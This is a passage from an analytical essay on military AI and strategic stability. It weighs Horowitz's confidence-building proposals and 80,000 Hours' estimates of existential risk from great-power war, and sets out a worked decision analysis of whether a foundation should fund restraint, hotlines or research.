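| Slowing military AI | Probably helps | Probably harms | Whether both sides slow down |
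| Denying chips to rivals | Unclear | Probably harms | How the rival reacts |
| Racing for a lead | Probably harms | Unclear | How large the lead becomes |

These entries are judgements, and the last two depend on more than the direction of AI's effect. Someone who is sure AI is destabilising might still oppose chip restrictions, if the main danger is a gap between rivals and the restrictions widen it. Someone who thinks AI is stabilising might support a race because it brings the benefits sooner. They might also oppose one because the laggard could attack before it falls too far behind, or try the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

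In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz places his hopes in confidence-building measures, which are exchanges of information or agreed practices that lower the risk of unintended war. Rivals can agree on them because neither wants to fight by accident. These measures are usually less formal than arms control. They include notifying each other of activities, letting in observers, following common rules for military operations and limiting how ready forces are to fight.

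His most specific proposal is an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. That agreement's notification procedures made each navy less likely to misunderstand what the other's ships were doing. Under his proposal, states would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy, so that a rival that encounters a malfunctioning drone has some reason to believe it is malfunctioning.

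Horowitz also suggests that states agree to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. They could still use AI to recognise patterns in early-warning data, but they would give up systems that launch automatically. The existing pledges partly achieve this, but they are not binding.

Horowitz's third idea is to share technology that makes AI safer without making it more capable. The precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. Horowitz admits that nobody yet knows what the AI equivalent would be.

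### Objections to the safer proposals

The benefits of such measures are easy to exaggerate. By Horowitz's account, even the Incidents at Sea Agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. An agreement for AI would face the added difficulty that a drone's level of autonomy, unlike a warship, can't be seen from outside. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime.

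False reassurance could cancel the benefit of hotlines and testing. Suppose a hotline halves the chance that an incident leads to war. If governments feel safer and take risks that cause three times as many incidents, the chance of war rises by half. Testing could have a similar effect. Suppose an untested system gives wrong answers 10% of the time and officers catch 70% of its errors, so 3% of its answers are uncaught errors. If testing cuts the error rate to 5%, but officers then trust the system more and catch only 30% of its errors, that share rises to 3.5%. This is plausible because the West Point cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch to an adviser's answer when the adviser had finished its testing.

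These dangers are a reason to combine testing with training, which Horowitz also recommends. They aren't a strong reason to avoid testing, since officers may trust an untested system too much anyway. Also, in the hotline example, the policy does harm only if behaviour changes a lot.

Another objection is that nobody can verify a promise about software. How much this matters depends on what a country would gain by cheating. Keeping a human in charge of its nuclear weapons makes a country less likely to start a war by mistake, even if its rival secretly breaks the same promise. So it would probably want to keep its promise even if it suspected cheating. A promise to slow down military AI is different, because a country that keeps it while its rival cheats may fall behind.

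The countries whose promises would matter most may be the least willing to make them. Horowitz expects governments that doubt they could retaliate to be reluctant to negotiate or sign an agreement. If only states with secure arsenals sign, the agreement will mostly prohibit things they didn't want to do anyway.

Sharing information can also help a rival. An honest accident report shows what a country's systems can do and where they fail, and safety advice may make the rival's weapons more reliable and therefore more effective. Horowitz expects the United States to be especially cautious because it worries that China will overtake it. Early warning is a better place to start than weapons, because a more reliable Chinese warning system would be good for the United States, while a more reliable Chinese targeting system might not be.

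Despite these objections, the safer proposals keep most of their value whether AI makes war more or less likely. But they may achieve little. In the original example, the hotline gains only 2, and a foundation that always prefers safe projects gives up a possible gain of 10 from restraint.

### Would a war leave a lasting mark?

Garfinkel had a second reservation, for people whose main concern is the distant future. He thought a good deal of instability may have no lasting effect, a view he called "somewhat callous". A war that is mid-sized by historical standards could kill a great many people, but it isn't clear that it would make much difference several generations later.

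80,000 Hours estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance of existential catastrophe directly due to war over the next century. This estimate is based partly on a statistical model by Braumoeller, which implies that any given war has at least a one in 3,300 chance of causing human extinction. If there are 50 wars over the next 100 years, the total risk is about 1.5%.

80,000 Hours thinks this estimate is too high. An extinction-level war would have to be more than 100 times larger than the Second World War, far beyond anything in the data, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop before killing everyone. But the model may also underestimate the risk, because it counts only battle deaths and relies partly on 19th-century wars fought with cannons and horses.

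A different method gives a much lower figure. 80,000 Hours has estimated the existential risk from nuclear weapons over the next 100 years at around 0.01%, and guesses that half of this, 0.005%, comes from a major conflict. It then assumes the same 0.005% for each of four other routes (conventional war, biological weapons, AI and weapons not yet invented), for a total of 0.025%. After weighing the two methods, it settles on a range of 0.025% to 1% for an extinction-level war. It doubles both ends to allow for wars that would damage humanity's prospects without killing everyone.

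The upper end is 40 times the lower, and several of the inputs are placeholders. Still, the estimate largely supports Garfinkel's reservation. If there is a 50% chance of at least one great-power war in the century, and all of the risk comes from such wars, then a war would have between a 0.1% and 4% chance of ruining humanity's prospects. A policy that cut the whole risk by a tenth would reduce the chance of existential catastrophe by between 0.005 and 0.2 percentage points.

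These figures leave out the harm that tension does without a war. During the Cold War, for example, accidental releases from the Soviet biological weapons programme killed dozens of people. Tension can also stop governments from cooperating, as when China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in 2022 in protest at American actions over Taiwan. 80,000 Hours worries that tension will also lead rivals to neglect the safety of advanced AI in their hurry.

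This indirect harm could easily be larger than the direct harm. Suppose that other existential risks total 5% this century (an invented figure) and that high tension raises that total by a tenth. The increase is 0.5 percentage points, which is ten times the lower estimate of the direct risk from war and a quarter of the upper one.

The reply is good, but it changes the question. If tension causes most of the harm, longtermists need to know whether AI makes great powers more hostile to each other, as well as whether it makes them more likely to fight. Fear of AI-enabled weapons could keep the peace and still ruin cooperation on everything else.

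Wars that don't threaten extinction can also have lasting effects, good or bad. Garfinkel gave the outcome of the Second World War as an example of an effect that might last for centuries. 80,000 Hours notes that democracy spread after that war and that the new international institutions reflected liberal values. Nobody could have been confident of this in 1939, and the long-run effects of the next war are just as hard to foresee. The deaths it would cause are reason enough to prevent it, whatever its long-run effects.

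A longtermist who accepts the reservation should concentrate on the wars that might become enormous. In a chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke asked which uses could contribute to a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years. They judged that swarms of autonomous weapons weren't likely to cause one in the near term, because they are too expensive and too hard to produce in the numbers needed to compete with existing means of mass killing. They thought the use of AI in or around nuclear weapons was considerably more dangerous. The judgement about swarms may not last, because production costs can fall, but for now the comparison is a reason to put human control of nuclear use ahead of most other proposals.

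### Research or other work against war

A donor who wants to prevent war could fund research on AI's effects or something more direct, such as diplomacy. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 13,000 people already work on the most important questions about great-power war, nearly all of them in the American government. It assumes that 5% of both the 250,000 relevant officials and the 10,000 researchers focus on these questions. Including other countries might double or triple the total. 80,000 Hours earlier estimated that about 400 people work on existential risks from advanced AI. An additional person who works on AI and war together is therefore more likely to find something important that nobody else is doing.

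80,000 Hours also guesses that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. But work against war reduces all five routes to catastrophe at once. If the five were equally important, war work would do about half as much good as work on one of them, which may be why 80,000 Hours recommends it mainly to people who would be two or three times as effective at it. 80,000 Hours calls the calculation very rough.

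These comparisons support specialising in the overlap between AI and war, but they don't show that the field needs research. 80,000 Hours suspects that the bottleneck in foreign policy is putting ideas into practice. But it also says that researchers disagree about questions as basic as when deterrence works, and that few policies are clearly beneficial, which weakens its argument. Garfinkel thought that examining the case for prioritising AI might be especially valuable because the answer could influence the effective altruism movement's spending for years.

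The value of research depends on how reliable it is. The foundation would gain 3.5 from learning the direction if the answer were certain to be right. A study that is right 80% of the time is worth about 1.8. One that is right 60% of the time is worth only 0.02, because even if it found that AI was stabilising, the probability that AI is destabilising would fall only from 65% to 55%, barely enough to change the foundation's choice.

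The same figures show the most the foundation should spend on research, if the good a project does is proportional to the money left for it. A study that is always right would be worth up to 49% of the budget, one that is right 80% of the time up to 32%, and one that is right 60% of the time no more than about 0.5%. A study of AI's net effect is likely to be near the bottom of that range, because there is so little existing evidence about the direction.

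Delay can also make an answer less useful. Suppose that by the time an infallible answer arrives, restraint can do only half as much good or harm as before, while the hotline is still worth 2. Waiting is then worth 3.95 on average, slightly more than the 3.7 from choosing restraint at once. With the study that is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 3.1, so the foundation should choose restraint without waiting for the study.

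Research on the net effect will probably come too late for many of the choices that matter. Measuring that effect by counting wars would take more than a century, and the United States has been restricting chip exports since 2022. Research on narrower questions is more likely to help in time. Researchers can find out within weeks whether a language model gives consistent advice about a crisis, and perhaps within a few years whether officers trust a tested system too much or whether hacking tools make teams more aggressive. The answers would help governments decide which systems to restrain, even without showing whether AI makes war more likely overall. That could make restraint less harmful if AI turns out to be stabilising.

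The foundation could act while it is still learning, by starting with restraint and switching to the hotline if research later showed that AI was stabilising. If restraint had done half its damage by then, the foundation would have lost 4 and could still gain 2. Averaged over both possibilities, this plan is worth 5.8, compared with 3.7 for choosing restraint and never checking. The plan works only if governments are willing to give up a restraint once they have agreed to it, so the campaign should ask from the beginning for one that lapses unless they renew it.
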